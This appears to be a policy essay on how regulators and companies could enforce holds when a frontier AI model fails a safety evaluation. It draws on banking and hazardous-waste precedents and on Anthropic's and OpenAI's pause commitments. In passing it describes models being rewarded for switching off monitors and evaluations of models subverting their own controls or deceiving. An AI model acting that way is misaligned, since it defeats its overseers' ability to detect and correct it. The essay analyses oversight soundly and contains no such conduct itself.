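The maintainers of the vulnerable software also need details of its flaws to repair them, but B and C don't. Information about misaligned behaviour is often easier to share. If a faulty environment rewarded M for switching off monitors, the developer could send that environment to B, which could search its own training data for similar tasks. Commercial secrecy is likely to be the main obstacle. Evaluators should still keep detailed accounts of M's tricks off the public internet, where future models might train on them.

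The training method behind a dangerous ability is the hardest information to handle. B needs to know the method to judge whether its own is similar, but B might also use that knowledge to catch up with M. An auditor could reduce this problem by keeping the method secret, testing all three models itself and giving each company only its own result. C would then have to stop based on evidence it could not fully examine, so it should be able to ask a second auditor to repeat the test under the same secrecy. Using an auditor would also fit Alaga and Schuett's advice that companies avoid exchanging commercially sensitive information.

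Alaga and Schuett would stop companies from publishing work related to a dangerous capability, while Plan A would make frontier research public and keep only the weights of frontier models private. Publishing is safer if inspectors watch nearly all the chips, because few people could then use what they learned. But in Plan A's own example, continual learning would be "a huge gift" to hidden projects. A dangerous method should therefore stay restricted until inspectors can account for the computing power needed to use it.

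Governments would also have to share some of this with each other. Amodei welcomes a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents. But if M failed because it could attack software, reporting the failure would reveal that an American company had built a powerful cyberweapon. The first message could describe the systems at risk and the defences that work, without explaining how M breaks in. China could then protect its networks and test its own models, but it would have to trust the American evaluators about the rest.

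## Who declares a failure, and what happens if nobody acts

Failing the gate has consequences only if someone declares that M has failed and someone else imposes the promised hold. But the developer may see the bad result first and keep quiet about it, and a regulator who promised a hold before M existed may later decide against it.

### Why a regulator might back down

A hold is easy to promise before training begins but harder to impose after M has failed, because the losses start immediately. The developer loses revenue, customers wait longer for better models, and officials hear that the country is giving up its lead. The public gets a lower chance of an accident, but that benefit is spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know they received it.

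Companies face similar pressure when they set their own rules. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait, well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for a legal rule. The Straits Times links that choice to pressure from investors to release models quickly. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a well-meaning government may not follow its own plans. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It can announce that it won't pay for flood protection, but dams and levees become worth their cost once there are enough houses. People expect the government to give in, so they build.

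The same thing can happen with M. Suppose extra safety work during training would cost the developer $100 million and cut M's chance of failing from 50% to 10%. A six-month hold would cost the developer $1 billion and the public $600 million in delayed benefits. Going ahead after a failure would cause $500 million of expected harm.

1. Before training, the regulator announces that a failure will lead to a hold. If the developer believes this, the safety work saves it 40% of $1 billion, or $400 million, for an outlay of $100 million.
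2. If M fails anyway, the regulator compares the $600 million cost of a hold with the $500 million of harm it would prevent, and grants a waiver.
3. The developer foresees the waiver before it starts training. It skips the safety work, and M has a 50% chance of failing.

The expected cost to society is then 50% of $500 million, or $250 million. If the regulator had to impose the hold, the cost would be $100 million for the safety work plus 10% of $600 million, or $160 million in total. The binding rule is better overall, even though each hold costs more than the harm it prevents. Even an uncertain threat can be enough, since in this example the safety work pays for itself if the developer thinks a hold is more than 25% likely.

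Kydland and Prescott wanted rules for economic policy to be simple, so that everyone could see when a government departed from them, and hard to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. A gate could have similar protection if changes to the default applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that nobody could change the default for M in response to its failure.

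Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin studied a related problem in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). A lender funds a project that turns out badly and needs a second loan. The first loan is already spent, so the second is worth making if it will return more than it costs. Borrowers with poor projects know this and apply for the first loan anyway.

M's training run cost $500 million. Suppose that using M would bring $700 million in benefits, of which the developer would collect $600 million, and cause $300 million of expected harm to other people. Before training, the benefits are $100 million less than the training cost and the harm combined, so nobody should train M. After training, the $500 million has already been spent, and using M looks $400 million better than withdrawing it. A developer that expects the regulator to reason this way can train M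 and expect to make $100 million. If it instead expects the regulator to withdraw M, it has no reason to start training, because it would expect to lose the $500 million.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, dividing the lending among several creditors makes the threat to cut off a bad project more believable. The first lender can't afford the rescue alone and has to share the proceeds with a newcomer, so it has less reason to monitor the project closely. This makes a rescue less profitable. The nearest equivalent for a gate is to require that bodies that gain nothing from M's success approve any waiver. The comparison is loose, since these bodies could veto a waiver but would not make M less valuable. Dewatripont and Maskin also found that divided lending can turn away good projects that pay off slowly. A strict gate would likewise stop some models that more work could have made safe.

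A regulator can also intervene before the developer has spent most of the money. When the developer has spent $50 million on M's run, finishing it would cost another $450 million, and stopping would leave the developer $50 million better off. Once the developer has spent more than $100 million, finishing looks better. In this example, a check would have to come in the first fifth of the run, when M might not yet show the fault that later made it fail.

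### What should happen by default

Every deadline needs a rule for what happens if it passes without a decision. If the developer may then proceed, an understaffed agency lets M through by neglect. The developer also gains from delay, so it could submit thousands of pages shortly before the deadline. If the developer must instead wait for approval, a slow agency can block a safe model without giving a reason. Officials may not hurry, because people blame them more for accidents they allowed than for useful models they delayed.

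Which mistake is worse depends on how likely M is to be unsafe. Let u be that probability, H the harm from letting an unsafe model proceed, and D the cost of delaying a safe one. When nobody decides, letting developers proceed costs u × H on average, and stopping them costs (1 − u) × D. Stopping is better when

H ÷ D > (1 − u) ÷ u

If M is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, stopping is the better default when the harm from using an unsafe model would exceed the loss from delaying a safe one. If a failed test has raised the chance that M is unsafe to 90%, as in the earlier example about retries, the harm only has to exceed a ninth of that loss. If the agency doesn't respond to a failure, the default should therefore be to stop, even if the agency treats silence as permission in more routine matters. The stop also has to work, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. Permission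 to use M could expire unless someone renews it, so that access would end without anyone having to order a shutdown.

The burden of proof is a separate choice, and it matters most when the evidence is close to the threshold. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If a gate had required a stop at 2, the side with the burden of proof would have lost, whether that was a regulator trying to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or Anthropic trying to show that it hadn't.

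Requiring the regulator to prove danger is a weak arrangement, because the developer controls most of the evidence and gains from any ambiguity in it. But if the developer has to prove safety and nobody knows how, the hold may never end, and companies may be rewarded for writing persuasive documents. A failed test is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, provided that the regulator has stated in advance what evidence would be enough. The regulator should have to justify deleting a model, because nobody can undo a deletion.

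An automatic consequence is one way to avoid the problem Kydland and Prescott described, but it can be costly when the test is faulty. Suppose the evaluators' software breaks and wrongly fails M. The developer loses $1 billion if nobody may lift the six-month hold early, but about $170 million if independent reviewers can confirm the error and end the hold within a month. If one in ten safe models fails by mistake, that review would cut the expected cost of false alarms from $100 million to $17 million per safe model.

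The reviewers should decide only whether the test met conditions written down beforehand. If they may also consider whether the hold is too expensive, they face the same temptation to back down that the regulator did.

Automatic rules also move the pressure from the regulator to the evaluators. When a "fail" automatically costs a company $1 billion, the company will argue about the scoring, and evaluators who think the penalty is excessive may hesitate to record the failure. So it makes sense to keep the automatic consequences moderate, perhaps a hold and a ban on using M for AI research, and to leave a lower ceiling or deletion to a separate decision.

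Officials with full discretion can fit their response to the fault, but a company may not know what it has to do or whether they are treating it fairly. According to Parekh, Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

Even an automatic rule needs a waiver process. A single official can act quickly, but the developer then has only one person to persuade. Suppose an official has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure for an unjustified waiver. If five out of seven committee members have to agree, and each has an independent 30% chance of giving in, the chance of an unjustified waiver falls to about 3%. The committee can still recognise real mistakes. If each member would independently support a justified waiver 80% of the time, the committee would grant it about 85% of the time.

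The calculation is much less encouraging if one president appoints all seven members, or if they all rely on the same briefing from the developer. Three stubborn members can also keep a mistaken hold in place. A committee may be too slow in an emergency, such as a cyberattack that M could help stop, so one official could be allowed to grant a one-week waiver that lapses unless the committee confirms it.

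Publishing each member's vote and reasons would make an unjustified waiver more embarrassing. This would help less if the government classified the reasons. Some details, such as how M attacks software, would have to stay secret anyway.

### When honesty pays

All of this assumes that the regulator knows about the failure. Suppose the developer's own tests show that M would fail, and nobody outside the company has seen them. Reporting the result brings the fallback, which costs the developer L. If it conceals the result, outsiders discover this with probability q, and the developer then faces the fallback plus a fine F. Concealment therefore has an expected cost of

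q × (L + F)

Honesty pays when L is no greater than this, which means that

F ≥ L(1 − q) ÷ q

If the chance of detection is one quarter, the fine has to be three times the cost of the fallback. The table applies this to two figures from the example about rivals, where a six-month hold cost M's developer $1 billion if every company stopped and $4 billion if only M's developer stopped.

| Chance of detection | Smallest sufficient fine | If the fallback costs $1 billion | If it costs $4 billion |
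|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9L | $9 billion | $36 billion |
| 25% | 3L | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| 50% | L | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 75% | L ÷ 3 | $0.33 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 90% | L ÷ 9 | $0.11 billion | $0.44 billion |

Harsher fallbacks therefore need better detection, unless fines can rise with them. In practice fines have limits, because laws cap them and a company can't pay more than it has. Under the EU AI Act's 3% cap, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest chance of detection that makes honesty pay:

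q = L ÷ (L + F)

This comes to 40% for the $1 billion hold and 73% for the $4 billion hold. If the regulator also deletes M, which cost $500 million to train, the 40% rises to 50%. A regulator who makes the fallback harsher without improving detection may get fewer reported failures.

The formula leaves out anything the developer gains while the secret lasts. If M helps build a successor worth $500 million to the developer, which keeps that gain even after being caught, the fine needed at a one-quarter chance of detection rises from $3 billion to $5 billion. A regulator could reduce this gain by forbidding the use of anything the developer made with M's help, but it would be hard to establish what M had helped make.

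Having several independent ways to discover the result reduces the fine needed. If outside evaluators have a 25% chance of discovering it and a whistleblower has a separate 25% chance of exposing it, the combined chance is about 44%. The fine then needs to be only about 1.3 times the cost of the fallback, compared with three times if there were only one 25% chance of discovery.

The regulator could also reduce the penalty for companies that report their own failures. If reporting honestly halves a company's loss from the fallback, a fine equal to L is enough when the chance of detection is one in four. But the regulator can't shorten a hold that M's fault still makes necessary, so it would have to reduce other parts of the penalty, such as an extra waiting period before a retry.

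None of this works if the developer avoids running the test. Outside evaluators need to choose some of the tests and run them on a schedule the company doesn't control. Penalties for lying would also miss statements that are accurate but incomplete. Anthropic's public statement about its research speed matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty that mattered most near the threshold. Developers should have to give the regulator the full estimate with its uncertainty, even if the public sees a shorter version.

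### Who can stop a developer today

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training methods and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

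Anthropic has since given this access to six people from METR. They work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

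METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also reported that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

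This lets METR warn the public, but not stop M. The redactions would also make a warning easier to dispute, since outsiders couldn't check most of the evidence. A gate could let the regulator see everything while keeping commercial secrets out of public reports.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with banking because governments put supervisors in banks and back them with the threat of large fines. He also expects lower-paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, and quotes another critic's view that the company can revoke any authority METR has. Karpf wrote before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of his objection. His point about compulsion still stands, because an evaluator who can publish may embarrass a company into stopping but can't force it to.

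OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may reduce the problem of evaluators moving straight into jobs at the company.

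Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and may publicly describe the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception.

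Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

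If a gate counts an inconclusive result as a failure, M's developer would lose by restricting the evaluators' access, because they couldn't then pass M. The same restrictions wouldn't have that effect in OpenAI's pilot, where an inconclusive finding doesn't require the company to do anything.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for more oversight inside the companies. Mascellino describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

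A board committee could order a hold on M, and its members might be more willing to do so than managers whose pay depends on the next release. But the board would still have to decide whether its own company should lose $1 billion to protect mostly other people. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

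In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test and audit the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the companies describe.
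4. A waiting period limits how soon a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

On the last of these, Parekh reports that Amodei had also considered limiting the compute used for capabilities research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

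| Arrangement | Who can report a problem | Who can compel a stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, in public, subject to redactions | Anthropic |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor, within the scope it has agreed | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Internal checkers and an outside auditor, to a board committee | The company |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A government agency |

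Only the proposed law would take the final decision away from the developer. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits that rise only as companies prove their safeguards. According to Parekh, their proposal included no role for the government and no means of enforcement.

Amodei's law would still need to specify what happens if the agency does nothing. If the agency can only block, M's developer may proceed until it does. Requiring approval before each larger run would make the developer wait instead, but the agency would need enough evaluators to avoid stopping companies through delay alone.

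Some measures that make concealment less attractive appear in an earlier proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would require developers to test their most capable models and disclose the results. The Decoder reports that it also included civil penalties for false statements, whistleblower protection, and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious security incidents. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. Whistleblowers and assigned evaluators would both make detection more likely, so a smaller fine could deter concealment equally well.

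*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies that obey safety legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A developer that hid M's failure might then owe damages as well as the fine. But victims can win damages only after M has hurt them and they can show why, so lawsuits can't replace a power to stop M beforehand.

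Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would still need the signature of a president who says AI companies should police themselves. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, so a state could in principle create a binding gate first. Its law would have to apply to the company wherever it trains. Otherwise, M's developer could move the refused run to a data centre in another state.

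## How fixed consequences have fared in banking, environmental law and AI companies

A gate with fixed consequences would have precedents outside AI. In 1984, Congress passed a ban on burying untreated hazardous waste that would take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed its deadlines. In 1991, it took away much of American bank regulators' freedom to wait when a bank ran short of capital. Since 2023, AI companies have also promised to pause under certain conditions, but they decide for themselves whether those conditions have arisen.

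### Closing banks before the money runs out

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $950 million of debts has $50 million of capital, or 5% of its assets. Losses reduce capital first, and once it is gone, further losses in the United States fall largely on the deposit insurance fund, which protects customers' savings. The owners of a nearly bankrupt bank have a reason to gamble, because they keep any winnings and the fund covers most of the losses.

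In the 1980s, regulators often let weak banks and savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. *Bank Supervision* (1991), by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither increased capital nor corrected the underlying problems. The regulators had a wide choice of penalties but preferred to work informally with the banks, much as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict.

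Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls. According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance*, Congress meant it to address weaknesses in oversight that had added to the insurance losses of the 1980s. The table gives two of the ratios regulators use. The first counts safer assets, such as government bonds, at less than full value.

| Category | Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | Capital relative to all assets | Main consequence |
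|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must do more, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
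| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less | The regulator must normally have someone take over the bank within 90 days |

The regulator can waive the last step if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, agrees that another course would work better, so a single sympathetic official can't keep a failing bank open indefinitely. The two agencies must review the decision every 90 days, and after about nine months the conditions for keeping the bank open become much stricter.

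Prompt corrective action had its first severe test in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Use of prompt corrective action had grown tenfold since 2008, but every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through it.

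That comparison shows that the rules missed their main goal of closing banks before they cost the fund much money. It doesn't prove that the rules were useless. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, and some banks may have raised capital to avoid the restrictions and so never appeared among the failures. Regulators told GAO that the rules had encouraged banks to raise capital and had made closures more orderly.

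GAO put much of the blame on using capital as the trigger, because trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appears earlier. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital. Its borrowers will never repay $70 million of its loans, but the bank has not yet recorded any of these losses. On paper its capital is 5% of its assets and it faces no restrictions, although its losses exceed its capital. Once it records $31 million of the losses, its capital falls to $19 million, just under 2% of its remaining assets, and the regulator has to step in. Another $39 million of losses are still to come, so even if the regulator acts that day, the bank is $20 million short.

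The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) reported that regulators had applied the rules appropriately, but that the rules were less effective because they relied on capital and the economy declined suddenly. So the law overcame regulators' reluctance once a bank crossed a threshold, but before that point they still had discretion, which GAO found they did not use consistently. Banks also had some control over when to record a loss, much as M's developer would have some control over when the evaluators see a bad result.

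Bankers welcomed GAO's findings because they had long argued that regulators were too focused on capital, according to American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*. GAO asked regulators to consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier, rather than leaving more to their judgement. The options included a measure of how risky a bank's business was, the confidential ratings examiners already gave banks, and higher capital requirements at every level.

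In *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016), Kupiec favoured a ratio that compares a bank's resources for absorbing losses with its bad loans, and said depositors could use it too. In the example above, the ratio would have fallen once borrowers stopped paying, whether or not the bank had recorded a loss. But any single ratio can miss a danger it wasn't designed to measure. Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. Its main problem was bonds that had lost value when interest rates rose. Its borrowers were still paying, so a measure of bad loans would have given little warning.

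### A ban that started if the agency was late

A 1976 law gave the EPA 18 months to write basic rules for hazardous waste, and the agency took about two years longer than that. Congress therefore set a new timetable in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 and specified what would happen if the agency was late again.

The EPA had to decide how companies must treat each kind of waste before putting it in or on the ground. The deadline was November 1986 for solvents and wastes containing dioxins, and July 1987 for a second group. The agency had to divide the remaining wastes into three batches, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. Lawyers called the clauses that took effect if it missed a deadline "hammers". If it missed the 1986 or 1987 deadline, companies could no longer dispose of the wastes in that group on land. If it missed the 1988 or 1989 deadline, companies could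 still put the wastes in that batch in landfills that met certain technical standards, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. But in May 1990, land disposal would become illegal for every waste on the timetable that still had no standard.

Because of the hammers in the 1984 law, industry also needed the EPA to finish its rules. A company that dislikes a future rule normally gains from every month of delay, but under this law, delay could leave a chemical manufacturer with nowhere to put its waste.

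The EPA issued its rules on or very close to each date. It set no standards for some wastes in the first two batches, so the milder restrictions applied to them in the meantime. It signed the final set of rules on 8 May 1990, the last possible day.

The same law gave the EPA six months to decide on land disposal of any waste it newly classed as hazardous after 1984, but imposed no ban if the decision was late. The agency missed many of these deadlines, and an environmental group sued. Many of the wastes that the EPA added in 1990 had no treatment standard until 1994. The contrast is good evidence that the hammers worked, although they may also have slowed these other rules by drawing staff away.

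Such a hammer can make an agency decide on time, but the usual criticism is that an agency in a hurry will write bad rules, and two court rulings give this some support. In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not properly explained why it required the best available treatment for solvents and dioxins after first proposing limits based partly on the risk to health. In 1992, the same court struck down parts of the 1990 rules because they let companies dilute some wastes without dealing with the toxic chemicals in them. The first standard might have been stricter than necessary, and the second was too weak.

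The law also let the EPA delay a ban for up to two years if the country didn't have enough treatment capacity. The agency used this power repeatedly, including to delay the 1990 rules by three months. Because these delays had an end date, companies still had a reason to build treatment plants.

Another clause put the burden on the companies. Many landfills and similar sites were operating on temporary permission, which ended in November 1985 unless the owner had applied for a full permit and certified that the site met rules on groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility. More than half of the sites lost their permission. The outcome depended only on whether the owner had filed the right papers, so nobody had to prove that a particular landfill was leaking.

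### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic has the longest record of a pause commitment of any AI company. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

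Anthropic's procedure was to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, with the tests set to trigger slightly below the level of capability that worried the company. If a model triggered a test and the next level of protection against theft wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, revise the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its protections in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

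Anthropic would consider loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. It said in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fell behind | The only exception was an extreme emergency |
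| 2.0 (October 2024) | To pause training comparable models until the required security was in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same | Anthropic no longer promised to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | The security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay only in situations that depended on its competitors | Public goals and risk reports replaced many fixed requirements |
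| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, adding that it might pause in other cases too | Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice |

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was stricter in one respect. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. But it also contained the exception for rivals, again in a footnote. If another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

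Anthropic also narrowed the policy's security standard, in version 2.2, in the same month that it first applied the standard to its models. The company said the relevant threats did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but a standard is less convincing when the company that has to meet it can revise it just beforehand.

Version 3.0 went much further, and Anthropic gave three reasons besides the problem of competitors who don't pause. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to act. And some of the protections that later levels seemed to require, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for a single company to achieve.

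Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and it matters more for a compute gate. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have required a damaging pause. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and thought it would grow.

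Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 under the old policy shows how much could depend on such a judgment. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's report that the model had become too capable for most of the company's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this was unlikely even with three months of further work, three thought it likely with such work, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five in the minority. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it counted no one as believing that the model was close enough.

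The five may well have misunderstood the question, since some of their other answers were inconsistent with a yes. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers could have triggered stricter requirements. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic asked staff what they thought was likely, when its policy required it to rule the capability out, so an employee who saw a 10% chance would have counted as a no. In the same post, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt.

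Critics of version 3.0 mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but objected to how Anthropic had presented it. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking a promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that staff had made the early commitments sound firmer than they were, and says this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company gave people the wrong impression.

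Williams and Freund, who work with GovAI, a research organisation, are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the change at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, and that the new risk reports were valuable, especially for models used only inside the company. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also doubt that if Anthropic admitted to an unacceptable risk in a report, the public would react as it would to a pause.

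Karnofsky's argument about pressure is strong when a single company decides whether to trigger a pause and bears all the losses from it, but weaker when an outside evaluator decides and rivals face the same rule. Removing the consequence makes it easier for a company to admit a danger, but it also reduces the effect of the admission.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to develop strong defences against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, which required work from many teams that had other priorities. He found that preparation for the next level lacked the same urgency because the goals seemed out of reach. He thinks requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This fits the waste law, since companies already knew how to treat many of the wastes it covered.

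The commitment led to no publicly known pause in the nearly two and a half years before Anthropic dropped it. The six-week delay to pretraining came nine months later, when no rule required it. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect any frontier company to pause or slow significantly alone because of a policy of this kind. The delay doesn't contradict him, because Anthropic chose it and could set its length.

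### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI added its own exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

OpenAI said it would use the clause only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly announcing the adjustment and checking that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership decides whether to approve safeguard recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

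The last condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom, because two companies that each promised to stay safer than the other could not keep weakening their safeguards in turn. But the least careful developer would still set the minimum for everyone else. If a rival released a model as capable as M with filters that stop half of all attacks, the clause could let M's developer weaken its own filters from stopping 95% of attacks to stopping 51%, provided it judged the extra risk to be small.

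That judgement is difficult. If anyone can already use the rival's dangerous model, relaxing M's safeguards may add little harm. But a second model gives attackers another set of weaknesses to exploit, and it may be better at some tasks. The argument is much weaker for misaligned behaviour, because it is no safer for M to disable its monitors inside one company when a rival's model does the same inside another.

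The OpenAI clause takes effect only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote could apply when a rival was about to cross a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody knows what competitors are doing, the default is now to continue rather than to be cautious.

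At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, with no exception for what rivals did. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

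The Seoul commitments are the closest the industry has come to a common rule for a failed evaluation, but they are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so a company could raise a threshold that its model was about to cross. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its policy helped satisfy the commitments. The 2026 version of the policy separates what the company will do from what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. That is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the Seoul promise, which did not depend on what other companies did.

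### What a compute gate could borrow

The consequences in banking would transfer fairly well to a compute gate. A compute ceiling is a number, and a regulator can freeze it just as a bank regulator limits a bank's growth. Waivers can expire and require a second agency's agreement. The banking rules also apply to every insured bank, so a bank can't escape them by showing that a competitor has even less capital. A gate that didn't apply to every developer would have the same weakness as the AI companies' promises.

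Under the waste law, it was easy to establish whether the EPA had issued a standard by 8 May 1990. A gate could likewise tie some consequences to events that nobody can reasonably dispute. For example, a hold could start if evaluators had not approved M by a certain date, or if its developer had refused them access. This is safest when the missing work can be done, since otherwise the hold becomes an indefinite ban.

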